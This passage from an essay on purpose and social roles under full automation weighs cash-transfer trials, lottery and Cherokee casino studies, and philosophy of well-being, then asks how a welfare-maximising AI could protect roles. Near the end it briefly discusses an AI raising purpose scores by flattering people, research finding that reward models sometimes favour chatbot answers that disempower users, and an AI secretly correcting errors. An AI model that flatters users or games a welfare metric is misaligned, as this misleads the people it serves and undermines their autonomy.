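The lottery winners, in contrast, remained more satisfied with their lives many years later. It is unclear how much the two studies conflict. The trial paid each person $36,000 in all. At the rate found in the Swedish lottery study, a prize of that size would raise life satisfaction by only 0.013 standard deviations, too little for a trial of 3,000 people to detect. But if satisfaction depends on how much people have to spend each year, the grant was worth twice as much as a $100,000 prize spread over 20 years. It should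 then have raised satisfaction by about 0.07 standard deviations, which the trial might or might not have detected. Lasting wealth may also provide security that a temporary grant can't.

### What the smaller trials add

Many American cities have run similar experiments. Corinth and Mayhew, who work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 122 that began between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized trials with results on employment, the grants raised the share of people working by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest, they lowered it by 3.2 points.

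The larger trials deserve more trust. Half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, and their results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, which suggests a lot of chance variation. On average, researchers lost track of 37 percent of a trial's participants. Some reports also counted people who looked after relatives at home without pay as employed, which makes the job figures confusing, though it may be a sensible way to count social roles.

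The smaller trials also had more encouraging mental health results. In Stockton, California, 131 people received a guaranteed income from February 2019 to January 2021. According to *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, they reported less mental distress than the 200 people in a control group, and more freedom to explore new opportunities in work and caregiving. These benefits may be real, particularly for people whose incomes had varied widely from month to month. But the OpenResearch trial was several times larger, lost very few participants and lasted a year longer, so its disappointing results are stronger evidence.

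### Casino money and Cherokee children

All these grants went to a small part of each community and ended after a few years. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has paid every adult member a share of its casino profits since the late 1990s, whether or not they work. The payments initially averaged about $4,000 a year.

By luck, researchers at Duke University had begun following 1,420 children in the area in 1993, before the casino opened. About a quarter were Native American. The researchers could compare children before and after the payments began, and could also compare Cherokee children with neighbors whose families did not receive them.

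*Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (Costello et al., 2003) found that children whose families rose out of poverty after the payments began had fewer behavioral problems, such as aggression and defiance, but their anxiety and depression hardly changed. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland et al., 2010) followed the children to adulthood. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21 and reduced the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 percent. The parents did not work less, and they seem to have supervised their children more closely and got on better with them.

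Here, unlike in Universe 25, abundance was accompanied by better care of the young. This is strong evidence against the idea that a community will neglect its children if it receives unearned money, though the payments were too small for anyone to live on without working.

The casino also brought jobs and visitors, so the payments may not have caused all the benefits. The tribe held each child's share in trust until age 18 if the child finished high school and until 21 otherwise. Some teenagers may have stayed in school to get their money sooner, in which case they were responding to a reward they had to earn. The OpenResearch trial had no such rule and was much shorter than a childhood. Miller and colleagues found that it had no effect on the health of children in recipients' homes.

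### How much free time is too much?

None of these payments gave people much more free time. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial gained about 10 or 15 minutes a day on average, whereas someone who no longer has a full-time job gains about eight hours each weekday.

In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being*, Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021) looked at larger differences in free time. Among 21,736 Americans surveyed in detail about the previous day, well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, then leveled off, and fell after about five hours. In a survey of 13,639 working Americans, well-being also leveled off as free time increased, but did not clearly fall.

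Free time may cause little of the decline after five hours. People with seven free hours on an ordinary day are more likely to be ill, lonely or out of work, and any of these can make them unhappy. The psychologists adjusted for some differences like these but could not account for them all.

So the psychologists also ran experiments, asking people to imagine having a set amount of free time every day for at least six months. People who imagined 15 minutes expected to be stressed, and people who imagined seven hours expected to feel unproductive. Both groups expected lower well-being than people who imagined three and a half hours. In another experiment, they told some people to picture spending the time productively, for example on exercise or a hobby, and others to picture watching television or using the computer. Seven hours seemed worse than three and a half only to those who pictured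 spending the time unproductively.

The experiments show what people expect, and people may be wrong about a life they have never tried. The participants also grew up in a society that admires busyness, so their answers may partly reflect what they think a respectable person should feel. Still, both the surveys and the experiments fit the view that the amount of free time matters less than what people do with it. If so, a welfare program that provides money and free time leaves recipients with the harder task of using that time well.

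### Does free time lead to absorbing activity?

*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers four common answers to how people will live after automation: they will make art, think and read, care for each other, or play games. It argues that all four fail because free time alone does not make people able to engage deeply with anything. That ability, it argues, requires "formation," meaning years of practice in a community with high standards, preferably in youth.

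The essay's evidence is mainly about how few people pursue such activities seriously now. More than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2 percent center their lives on it. The typical reader finishes two books a year. The author concludes that automation would give people who dabble more time to do so and leave everyone else with nothing to replace work.

These figures can't establish that claim, because most of the dabblers have jobs. A nurse who plays the cello on Sundays, for example, may be a dabbler only because she works the other days. Testing the claim requires studying people who gained free time.

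The OpenResearch trial is a fair test, and at first sight it supports the essay. Recipients did not spend more time on self-improvement, and the number of degrees they earned did not rise significantly. They did not become more active citizens either. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that nearly all the recipients interviewed thought the money had made no difference to their political participation. Those who did get more involved often credited other people. One woman started going to political events because a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic invited her, and the invitation mattered more than having time.

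But an hour or two a week is not enough to learn an instrument or run a youth club. Many recipients had small children, and all of them knew the grant would end after three years. Rest may have been the best use of the extra time. The trial therefore shows that a little free time doesn't lead to serious new activity, which is a weaker claim than the essay's.

The Swedish winners had longer to develop new interests, but they did not move into new occupations. The researchers did not ask whether the winners took up hobbies such as painting or singing in a choir. Their slightly greater satisfaction with their spare time suggests that they were not bored.

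The essay has weaker evidence for its claim that the window for formation closes early, so that the adults whom automation displaces are "already formed." Its best evidence is that attitudes to reading in late adolescence explain a third of the differences in how much people read 40 years later. Other things, many of which happen after school, explain the remaining two-thirds. The American housewives who moved into paid jobs were adults, and so are the low-paid workers who gain a sense of purpose in retirement.

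The author, who runs an organization that teaches Socratic dialogue, admits that good mentors are scarce and that nobody knows how to train enough of them. A reader's comment under the essay makes a more basic objection, asking "What if I don't want to be excellent?" and arguing that some people find meaning in the mundane. A grandfather who cooks for his family and walks the dog has aims worth pursuing, even though they wouldn't qualify him for a guild. Most people with jobs today don't meet the essay's standard for absorbing activity, so that standard can't be the minimum for a life with purpose.

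A modest form of the essay's central claim still holds. People with more free time don't automatically fill it with things they care about, and those who already have friends, skills or a club to go to will probably use it better than those who have none of these.

### Richer countries and less meaning

Comparisons between countries seem to give the broadest test of how plenty affects purpose. As described in the previous section, Oishi and Diener (2014) compared 132 countries in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*. People in poorer, more religious countries reported more meaning, but people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives. Religion remained the main explanation for the gap in meaning even after the psychologists controlled for education, birth rates and individualism.

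Newer data show a similar pattern. The Global Flourishing Study surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories, with plans to question the same people every year for five years. In the first report, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that several rich countries did well on financial security and how people rated their lives, but less well on meaning and relationships. Indonesia had the highest overall score and Japan the lowest. People who regularly attended religious services tended to score higher in almost every country.

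People in Japan and Sweden report less meaning in life than people in poorer countries, but this doesn't prove that wealth reduces meaning. Most working-age adults in both countries have jobs, so a lack of work can't explain the difference. If wealth does reduce meaning, it must do so in some other way.

As with crowded city districts, a pattern among countries may not hold among the people in them. In the Japanese survey of *ikigai*, people with higher incomes reported slightly more purpose. A Japanese worker who gets a raise therefore has no reason to expect his life to become less meaningful, even though Japan is rich and its people report little meaning in their lives.

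The measure is also crude. Oishi and Diener's data came from a yes-or-no question, and about nine in ten people said yes. The answers don't distinguish people with a strong vocation from people who think, on reflection, that life has a point. Translators may also have struggled to find equivalent words for "purpose," and people in a religious country may feel that only one answer is acceptable.

Whether wealth reduces meaning depends on why rich countries are less religious. If some countries stayed religious for historical reasons, wealth may do no harm to meaning. But if growing rich weakens religion, and weaker religion leaves people with less meaning, then wealth does reduce meaning, and adjusting for religion hides the effect. Data from a single year can't separate these possibilities. The Global Flourishing Study may help, because it will show whether people who stop attending services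 later report less meaning, though its five years are short compared with the time a country takes to grow rich.

### How close is this to full automation?

The table compares the payments with what Musk forecasts.

| Case | Extra money | How long it lasts | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery prize of $100,000 | About $6,000 a year | 20 years, if the winner spreads it out | A few players |
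| OpenResearch trial | $12,000 a year | Three years | 1,000 people in two states |
| Eastern Band of Cherokee | About $4,000 a year per adult in the early period | Indefinitely | Every adult member |
| Musk's forecast | A "high income" | Indefinitely | Everyone |

All the payments were too small to replace a good salary, and only the Cherokee payments reached a whole community. Both limits may make the effects on work look smaller than they would be under automation. Corinth and Mayhew warn that even the best trials may be a poor guide to a permanent, universal income. A 30-year-old who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep her job, and she may still feel that her neighbors expect her to work.

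The most important difference between these studies and full automation is that the recipients could still get jobs. A lottery winner who finds her days empty can ask for more hours. OpenResearch recipients looked harder for work in the final year, as the end of the payments approached. So people in these studies who kept working chose to, and those who stopped could usually go back. Under full automation, they could not return to paid work.

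The mice in Universe 25 had free food, but most young males could not get a territory. People in the cash studies received free money, and jobs were still available to them. Their lives did not break down, which suggests that free food is not the part of the mouse experiment to worry about. The cash studies can't show how people would fare if they had plenty and nobody needed their work.

Swedish records might allow a closer test. Some lottery winners must later have lost their jobs when a factory or office closed. Researchers could compare the winners of large prizes with the winners of small ones, and with colleagues who kept their jobs. If large prizes protected people's life satisfaction but not their sense of purpose, money would have made up for only part of the harm of losing a job. Researchers would have to ask about purpose directly, which the 2016 survey did not do.

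## Is having a role good in itself, or only for what it brings?

Suppose researchers did follow Swedish lottery winners who later lost their jobs, and found that the money kept them satisfied but gave them no sense of purpose. We would know more about what happens to people who have plenty and lose their role, but not whether anyone should try to prevent that outcome, because that depends on whether a satisfied person is worse off without purpose.

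Philosophers disagree about whether having a role is good in itself. The most defensible view is that a role is good only for what it brings, which can include achievements and the chance to help other people as well as good feelings. If so, someone without a role may be missing something even if he never notices.

### From distress to duty

The philosopher David Hume complained in the 18th century that writers on morals slide from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. People who want to preserve roles often argue in this way:

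1. People who lose their roles become distressed.
2. Therefore we ought to preserve people's roles.

The evidence for the first line is fairly good, at least for paid work. But the conclusion doesn't follow. A reader who thinks distress builds character could accept every study of unemployment and reject the conclusion without contradicting herself. To rule her out, the argument needs a moral premise:

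1. People who lose their roles become distressed.
2. Distress is bad for people, and we ought to prevent it when we can do so at a reasonable cost.
3. Preserving roles would prevent this distress at a reasonable cost, and nothing else would do it as well.
4. Therefore we ought to preserve people's roles.

This version works if its premises are true, but one of them, left unstated in the short version, is that nothing else would do as well. That claim is doubtful, because unemployed Germans became much more satisfied when they retired, although they had no more to do than before. If a new label removes the distress, this argument supports handing out labels, and it would equally support handing out a harmless drug that had the same effect.

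Many people will dislike the idea of the drug, probably because they hold a different moral premise, that a role is worth having even for someone who would be content without one. That premise doesn't depend on whether people without roles are distressed, so studies of distress can't support it.

A survey might show that nearly everyone wants other people to need them. Some philosophers think that what is good for a person is simply what she would want if she were well informed, and for them this result would be strong evidence that having a role is good in itself. But their view is one of several competing theories of well-being, and the survey can't show which one is right.

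### A contented man with nothing to do

Imagine Martin, a 45-year-old man who lives in a society where machines do all the necessary work. He has a good income and a pleasant flat. He goes for walks, watches films and sleeps well. He has no job or dependants and belongs to no club, and if he moved away, nobody would have to change their plans. He tells a researcher, truthfully, that he is content.

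Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. For them, Martin is missing something only if a role would have made him feel better. Many people who are out of work today feel mostly no worse from moment to moment than they did before. Hedonists would say much the same about them, and add that they overrate the harm when they sum up their lives.

Robert Nozick's "experience machine," from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine stimulates the brain to give people any experience they like. Someone plugged into it may believe she is curing cancer while she floats in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

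Critics reply that people may refuse for other reasons, such as fear of the unfamiliar. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, only about half chose to leave, and when he said they were prisoners in real life, most stayed. People's reluctance to plug in therefore seems to come partly from attachment to the life they know.

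A different example avoids this problem, because nobody has to choose anything. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they have all deceived him. His life seems to have gone worse than that of a man with the same feelings whose family really loved him. A strict hedonist has to deny this, and few people find the denial convincing.

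Even so, neither example shows that Martin is badly off. He isn't deceived about anything, and his walks are real. The examples show that contentment isn't all that matters, but we need a further argument that what Martin lacks is a role.

### What Martin wants, and why

Desire theorists judge a life by how far the person gets what he wants. If Martin wants only his walks and films, he has what he wants. But he could have come to want so little in several ways. He may have spent ten years looking for something useful to do, failed, and stopped wanting it. He may have had a demanding job and been glad to leave it. Or he may have grown up among people who had no roles and never learned what having one is like.

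The man who gave up after ten years resembles the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences. Many desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if he knew both lives well. This test helps with the Martin who never learned what a role is like, since he may be missing something he would have loved. The Martin who left a demanding job already knows both lives, so we have little reason to overrule him.

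Circumstances shape every desire, including the desire to work. Marie Jahoda thought that schools and employers had trained people to depend on a timetable. If we distrust Martin's contentment because his society taught it to him, we should also distrust a banker's longing for the office. A desire theorist can answer that origins don't matter in themselves, and that we should ask which desires a person would keep after learning how he acquired them. This test is fair in principle, but nobody can yet run it on people who have grown up without work.

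### Is a role on the list?

According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The lists commonly include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Perfectionists say such things are good because they develop or use the abilities that matter most in human beings. On most of these views, Martin is missing something, because he achieves little and contributes to nobody's life.

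Critics object that the list merely records what its author admires. Defenders reply that they test each entry against cases, such as the deceived businessman, and that hedonists also rely on judgment to say that pleasure is good. This puts the two sides in the same position, but it doesn't tell us what belongs on the list.

A role is probably not good in itself. Suppose Martin starts restoring old radios with great skill and leaves them anonymously at a hospital, where patients enjoy them. He has now achieved something and contributed to other people's lives, but he still has no recognized position. An official title might bring him thanks and company, which are also good, but it is hard to see what else it would add.

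Some roles seem to have no value for the person in them. A guard in an unjust prison, for example, has recognized tasks, as Calhoun's helpful rats did.

A father values being a father for his relationship with his child. Family roles may still seem to be an exception, because he doesn't value the role as a means to achievement and would be offended if someone offered him another way to get the same benefits. But if he pays for everything and never speaks to his daughter, he still has the role and has lost most of what was good about it. So a role seems to be good when it involves a real relationship, an achievement or a contribution, and someone can have any of these without a job.

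### What counts as an achievement

Martin's case depends partly on whether achievement is good even when nobody needs the result. In *Games and the Good*, an exchange with Tasioulas that uses games to examine this question, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves. He thinks difficulty largely explains why building up a successful business is an achievement and tying a shoelace normally is not.

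He explains this with a simple model. Each goal a person achieves, other than by luck, counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose Martin cooks a dinner that depends on a main course and a dessert, each of which depends on two smaller tasks. The four small tasks count for one unit each, the two courses for three each, and the dinner for seven, which makes 17. Seven unrelated tasks would total only seven. If Martin pressed a button and a machine delivered the dinner, he would get one unit.

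Success matters in this model too. If the friends never arrive and the dinner fails, Martin loses its seven units and is left with ten. Hurka adds that variety and precision make an achievement better, and that endlessly repeating the same task may be worth little.

Gwen Bradford, a former student of Hurka's, instead measures difficulty by effort in *Achievement* (2015), meaning how intensely and for how long a person has to try. This explains better than Hurka's measure why we admire someone who learns to walk again after an accident, since walking is not complicated. Hurka's measure is better at explaining why we admire a chess master who sees the winning move at once, although Bradford can reply that the master's years of practice also count as effort.

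Both accounts face the objection that difficulty can't be good in itself, because genocide is difficult. Hurka offers critics a weaker claim, that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. That answers the genocide objection but leaves another. If difficulty is good, a farmer who harvests by hand achieves more than his neighbor who uses a machine, which might imply that someone should take the machine away.

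Hurka's theory doesn't imply this, because achievement is one good among several, and the neighbor's machine gives her time for other things, which may be harder than harvesting. But the theory does imply that a machine's owner can lose something of value, even when she is glad to have the machine. An easier life may outweigh that loss, and usually does when the work was exhausting and the family was poor.

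### Would games be enough?

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people with everything they needed would spend their time playing games, and that this would be the best possible life. The book's hero is the insect in Aesop's fable that played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there, because carrying it would not be playing golf.

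A game in Suits's sense differs from hardship because it is voluntary. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing. Musk's gardener, who grows vegetables although buying them is easier, comes close to playing a game. One of Suits's characters builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill.

Hurka agrees that games are good in themselves, both because they are difficult and because the player loves the difficulty for its own sake. But he doesn't think games would be enough. If food appeared at the push of a button, people could still do everything farmers do, but they would no longer be feeding anyone. Someone who works all his life to save Venice has a better life if Venice survives because of him. For the same reason, Hurka thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov.

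This is the strongest objection to Suits, and it applies to any world without need. People there could not prevent harm that would otherwise have happened, as nurses do today. But nobody would keep people ill so that nurses could go on helping them, and Hurka himself replies that a world without need could still be better overall. He compares this to G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, because it would contain no pain.

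Games also offer more than Hurka's argument about difficulty suggests, because many of them create social roles. A football team depends on its goalkeeper, even though the match doesn't feed anyone, and her teammates will notice if she doesn't turn up. A robot might save more shots, but the rules can keep it off the pitch. A league with enough small teams can avoid leaving anyone in the position of Wicker's spare players.

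John Tasioulas, replying to Hurka, argues that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. He would have less reason to worry about Martin, who may be playing when he wanders through town without a plan. *Games and the Good Life* criticizes both men and argues that play and achievement each have value. That seems right for most clubs. The worst player in a chess club may get as much out of an evening as the best, though not the same things.

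### What automation takes from achievement

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most jobs put people under an employer's power and take up too much of their lives, and that many are insecure. But he worries about automation outside work. If AI also makes the scientific discoveries and solves the moral and political problems, people's efforts will contribute little to the good things that happen. In response, he favors a life like the one Suits described, in which people pursue games and other activities with invented stakes.

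The future Danaher describes differs from Nozick's machine in the ways that matter most, although a critic might equate the two. People would know that the stakes were invented, and their opponents, friends and skills would be real. They would lack the good that Hurka's nurse and farmer have, and Danaher accepts that this is a loss.

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI creates "achievement gaps" in the workplace. A radiologist who once found tumors herself may now approve a machine's findings. Her patients do at least as well as before, but she can take less credit for it.

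Daniel Tigard shares their general concern about automation, but he argues in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* that the idea of a gap rests on several ambiguities and is much less worrying than widespread automation itself. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes the weak claim that automation may open some gaps from the strong claim that it may leave people with fewer chances for achievement at work overall.

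The distinction matters because the weak claim is almost certainly true and not very alarming. The radiologist may lose one kind of achievement and gain another, perhaps by running a screening program that would once have needed a staff of 30. Evidence that she has lost something doesn't show that she has lost more than she gained. But this reply works only while people still have work to do. If Musk is right, machines will take the new tasks as well, and the strong claim will be true of paid work whatever happens during the transition.

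### Purposes that a machine can't take over

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem from jobs to what people do in their free time. When machines do all the paid work, people may plan to spend their time on exercise, study and bringing up children. A sufficiently advanced technology could make much of this unnecessary too, by keeping people fit without exercise, giving them knowledge without study, and perhaps even caring for their children better than they do.

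Bostrom doesn't conclude that life would be empty. People could still enjoy themselves, appreciate beautiful things and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that exclude shortcuts, as game players do. He told The Independent he hoped people would become "more broad-minded" about what they might eventually get and want.

An invented goal is weak because the person who set it can drop it whenever it becomes tedious. Bostrom's best answer involves other people. If a grandmother wants a letter that her grandson wrote himself, no machine can write it for him, however good its prose. If he promised a dying friend that he would look after her garden, he can't release himself from the promise. These purposes survive because they depend on a particular person's effort, and someone else cares whether he makes it. They also restore much of what was good about roles, even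 when letters and gardens are plentiful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed similar questions in a series of essays on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. He thought people should eliminate dull work to make room for better challenges, not to avoid challenge altogether. He was also uneasy about the Culture, the rich society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where humans live comfortably alongside far more intelligent machines called Minds. Yudkowsky thought the presence of the Minds diminished the human characters' lives, since the Minds do nearly everything important.

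Yudkowsky argues against altering people's brains so that they enjoy whatever life they have. People value other things besides happiness, he says, and a change that made them stop caring about those things would be a loss by their present standards. This is a good reason for people today to refuse the change, but it doesn't show that people who had already made it, or who grew up happily among the Minds, would be mistaken about their own lives. His complaint about the Culture also depends on comparing people with Minds. Better doctors in the capital don't make a village doctor's work worth less as long as the villagers still come to her, but the trouble in the Culture is that a Mind could treat all her patients.

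### Four views from 2026

Some recent writers doubt that work gives most people much meaning to lose. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026) argues that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many others like the companionship but find the tasks tedious. He suggests that after a eucatastrophe (J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn that averts disaster), people could have the companionship without the tasks in a much improved form of village life. He adds that meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them.

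The trial in the Rohingya camps fits Chapman's claim that people value what surrounds the work more than the work itself. Most of the workers there were willing to do a dull clerical task without pay, which could suggest that they valued the work itself, but they seem to have gained mainly standing within their families. Chapman's confidence that new meanings will always appear is harder to defend, because they have kept appearing in societies where people needed one another's labor, and automation would change that condition.

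Chapman also thinks hoping for meaning in the future distracts people from the meaning in front of them. On that view, Martin's walks may be as meaningful as anything else. But purpose is partly about the future, so a person could have a lot of what Chapman calls meaning and very little purpose.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects too much meaning rather than too little. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicted that people will have to rebuild all their institutions around AI, and that the task will exhaust them. He said the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he expects AI to take less time than that, but more than a year or two. In the meantime, he foresees jobs gathering data for AI, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adopt the technology. He says AI has made him busier.

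Cowen's evidence is mostly about people like the ones in his audience. A new model every few weeks is exciting for someone who enjoys testing it, but being busy and under pressure isn't the same as having a purpose, and a person paid to be an experimental subject may not find much purpose in it. Cowen expects about two-thirds of London's well-paid "rule followers" to lose their place within 20 to 25 years. He could reply that he was describing the next few decades, which his listeners will live through, and he does allow that people may be playing the flute and petting sheep in some very distant future. That is fair, but his forecast is then compatible with a shortage of purpose after those decades.

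Stevenson fears that the gains from AI will leave many people behind for a long time. She also fears that even if incomes rise, the institutions and customs that give people purpose and status will not keep up. She thinks this has already happened to many men whose standing depended on physical work and a steady wage. When they lost those, they often also withdrew from their roles as partners, fathers and neighbors.

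Stevenson's remedy is to give more honor to roles outside the market, such as mentor, coach and caregiver. Customs about which roles are respectable do change, even if a society can't create respect by announcing it. Germans already respect pensioners who don't work, and Americans came to expect women to have jobs. Stevenson also quotes the feminist Germaine Greer, who said she had not fought to get women away from their vacuum cleaners in order to put them on the board of Hoover. Greer meant that women would gain little by exchanging one narrow measure of worth for another. A society that replaced careers with compulsory volunteering could make the same mistake.

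Cave is more concerned with how people should choose a future than with which one they should choose. He argues that besides avoiding catastrophe, people need hopeful visions of what AI could make possible. But because of the upheavals of the 20th century, he wants a pragmatic utopianism whose supporters are humble about their plans. The case for humility is that the theories of well-being conflict in Martin's case, and a government or an AI that acted on the wrong theory could do great harm. This leaves the question about Martin open, which can sound evasive, but humility doesn't make every future equally good. On all the theories, Martin is badly off if he is miserable and wants a role he can't get.

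### Giving hardship the credit

People adapt to a great deal. Some recover from serious injuries and say they would not undo them. Calhoun was impressed that his low-ranking rats invented a new way to dig, and the Huxiu essay on Universe 25 ended with advice to embrace pain. Such examples can make it seem that hardship is good for people and that plenty deprives them of it.

Adaptation is poor evidence for this because it shows that people can cope with hardship, not that hardship made them better off. We also hear mainly from those who coped. A woman who says she would not undo her illness is judging it with values and friendships she acquired because of it, much as Martin may be content because he has forgotten what he once wanted. If we distrust people's contentment with too little because it comes from adaptation, we should distrust their gratitude for suffering for the same reason.

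Defenders of hardship may be right that some abilities require struggle and that nobody learns patience from a life in which everything works, but Suits's definition shows why this isn't an argument for scarcity. A mountaineer accepts cold and danger because she wants to climb, and she can turn back, whereas a family without heating has no choice about the cold. People who need struggle can still find it in a rich society by climbing mountains, learning the violin or raising small children.

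Stevenson makes the point with a joke from *The Onion*, in which Chinese factory workers fear that robots will never replace them. Their jobs provide colleagues, a wage and a clear place in society, but they are still bad jobs, and people who have never had to do one should be careful about praising them.

### Whose idea of purpose?

Writers can also mistake purposes they don't share for a lack of purpose. Most people who write about life after work are academics, entrepreneurs or authors, who have unusually absorbing jobs and tend to regard a life without ambition as a kind of failure. Cowen, for example, expects AI to reduce the number of public intellectuals and feels that the world ought to have more of them, but he wondered whether that was just his "greedy, selfish little intuition."

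Perfectionist theories run the greatest risk here, because they judge a life by standards that the person living it may reject. Hurka's version is broader than it looks, because it scores a life by how well the person's goals fit together, regardless of how grand they are. A grandfather who plans a large family meal every Sunday may score higher than an executive who signs whatever comes across his desk. Even so, the model can show only that a more complex life would contain more of one good, not that the grandfather should want that life or that anyone should push him into it.

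If Martin tells a researcher that he has aims worth pursuing, a critic may still think those aims are trivial, but she is then applying her own standard of value and should say so. The unemployment studies don't support her judgment, because most of the people in them wanted a job and felt bad without one.

Near the end of Suits's *The Grasshopper*, the hero has a vision of how this disagreement could bring down utopia. Some of its people decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than computer-made ones, and that scientists need to solve old problems again. Then they persuade others that the computers are enemies of humanity, and finally they ban them. The carpenter in Suits's utopia could already build by hand whenever he liked, so the ban gives him nothing new to do, but it forces everyone else to build by hand too, including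 people who only wanted somewhere to live.

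## How could a welfare-maximising AI protect roles without creating hardship?

In Suits's story, people ban computers because they believe they know what makes a life worth living. A welfare-maximising AI would also need a definition of a worthwhile life, which its designers would have to turn into something it can measure. The easiest thing to measure is how satisfied people say they are, but an AI could raise reported satisfaction while people's sense of purpose fell.

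### Satisfaction can rise while purpose falls

Suppose an AI manages the budget of a town where machines do nearly all the work. Residents rate their satisfaction and their purpose from 0 to 10. The AI has two plans for next year. One gives residents the largest possible payments. The other gives somewhat smaller payments and spends the rest on a repair workshop, a youth football league and evening classes, all run by residents. All three would close without that money.

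| | Satisfaction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Largest payments | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Smaller payments and local activities | 7.0 | 7.0 |

An AI that maximises only satisfaction chooses the largest payments. Adding purpose to the score changes that choice only if purpose makes up more than a fifth of it, the share at which the plans tie. At a tenth, the largest payments still score higher, at 7.25 to 7.0. The right share depends on which theory of well-being is correct, so more surveys wouldn't settle it.

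An AI could also raise a score for purpose by flattering people about how much they matter. Something similar already happens with chatbots. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use such ratings to train preference models, which predict the answers people will like. The researchers found that even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favored the answer more likely to disempower the user.

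Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to leave some decisions to others. But a thumbs-up records only what a user thinks at the time. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Asking people again months later would reveal some of this regret.

### Four ways to respond to role loss

The most direct way to keep jobs is to forbid machines from doing them. A ban deceives nobody, and the jobs would still provide pay, routine and colleagues. But it harms other people. If a machine reads scans better than a radiologist does, banning it protects her job but leaves some patients' cancers undetected. Repealing the ban later wouldn't help patients who had already died. A ban also keeps people in jobs they would gladly hand over to machines, such as cleaning sewers. Narrow bans are easier to defend. For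 instance, a country might reserve jury service for people because defendants want other people to judge them.

An AI could instead invent tasks, perhaps by paying people to check records that nobody will read. Workers who knew this might enjoy the task as a game, but they couldn't feel that anyone needed the result. Those who didn't know would be like the deceived businessman, whose life is worse than it feels to him. The refugees in the Rohingya trial benefited from a dull clerical task, but that doesn't show that a task would help people who knew it was useless. If people discovered that one task was fake, they would also have reason to doubt all the others, including the useful ones.

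Providing only income leaves people free to decide what to do. It deceives nobody, and a government can change the payment within months. However, it doesn't ensure that people will have roles to fill. The cash trials didn't test what happens when roles are scarce, because recipients could still get jobs. If clubs and training schemes disappear, rebuilding them will take much longer than changing a payment.

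The fourth policy is to keep open a range of voluntary roles in which a person's performance matters to someone else. For example, how much a team learns can depend on its coach, and whether fish return to a river can depend on the volunteers who restore it.

If people's roles have real consequences, their mistakes can harm others. A child taught by a person, for example, may get worse teaching than a machine could provide. If the AI secretly corrected every error before it mattered, the roles would have no real consequences, and the AI would be deceiving people who thought they did. The best candidates are therefore roles with modest stakes, and roles in which the people being served prefer a human. The AI could openly guard against disasters, as a lifeguard does at a swimming club, and leave smaller mistakes alone.

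Roles are voluntary only if people can refuse them and still have enough to live on. Calhoun's rats died in a role that was their only way to get water. There should also be more roles than people who want them, so that nobody has to fight for one as the young male mice in Universe 25 did.

| Policy | Autonomy | Deception | Cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid automation | Restricts workers and customers | None | High, including worse medical care | Easy to repeal, but some harm is permanent |
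| Invent useless tasks | Limited if people don't know the truth | Likely | Pay and wasted time | Hard once people lose trust |
| Provide income only | High | None | The payments | Easy to change, but lost institutions return slowly |
| Keep voluntary roles open | High if people can refuse | None if the AI is open about its help | Funding and some worse results | Fairly easy, one role at a time |

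Income and voluntary roles work best together. The income lets people refuse roles they dislike, and the roles give them something worthwhile to do if free time leaves them feeling useless. Both cost money, so an AI would have to judge whether the harm from losing roles is likely and severe enough to justify the expense.

### How much evidence would justify the cost?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that protecting roles lowers welfare by 3 units but prevents a loss of 10 units if role loss is harmful. If *p* is the probability that role loss is harmful, the average gain from protecting roles is 10*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.3.

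Suppose the AI starts with a probability of 0.2. It can update this figure with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

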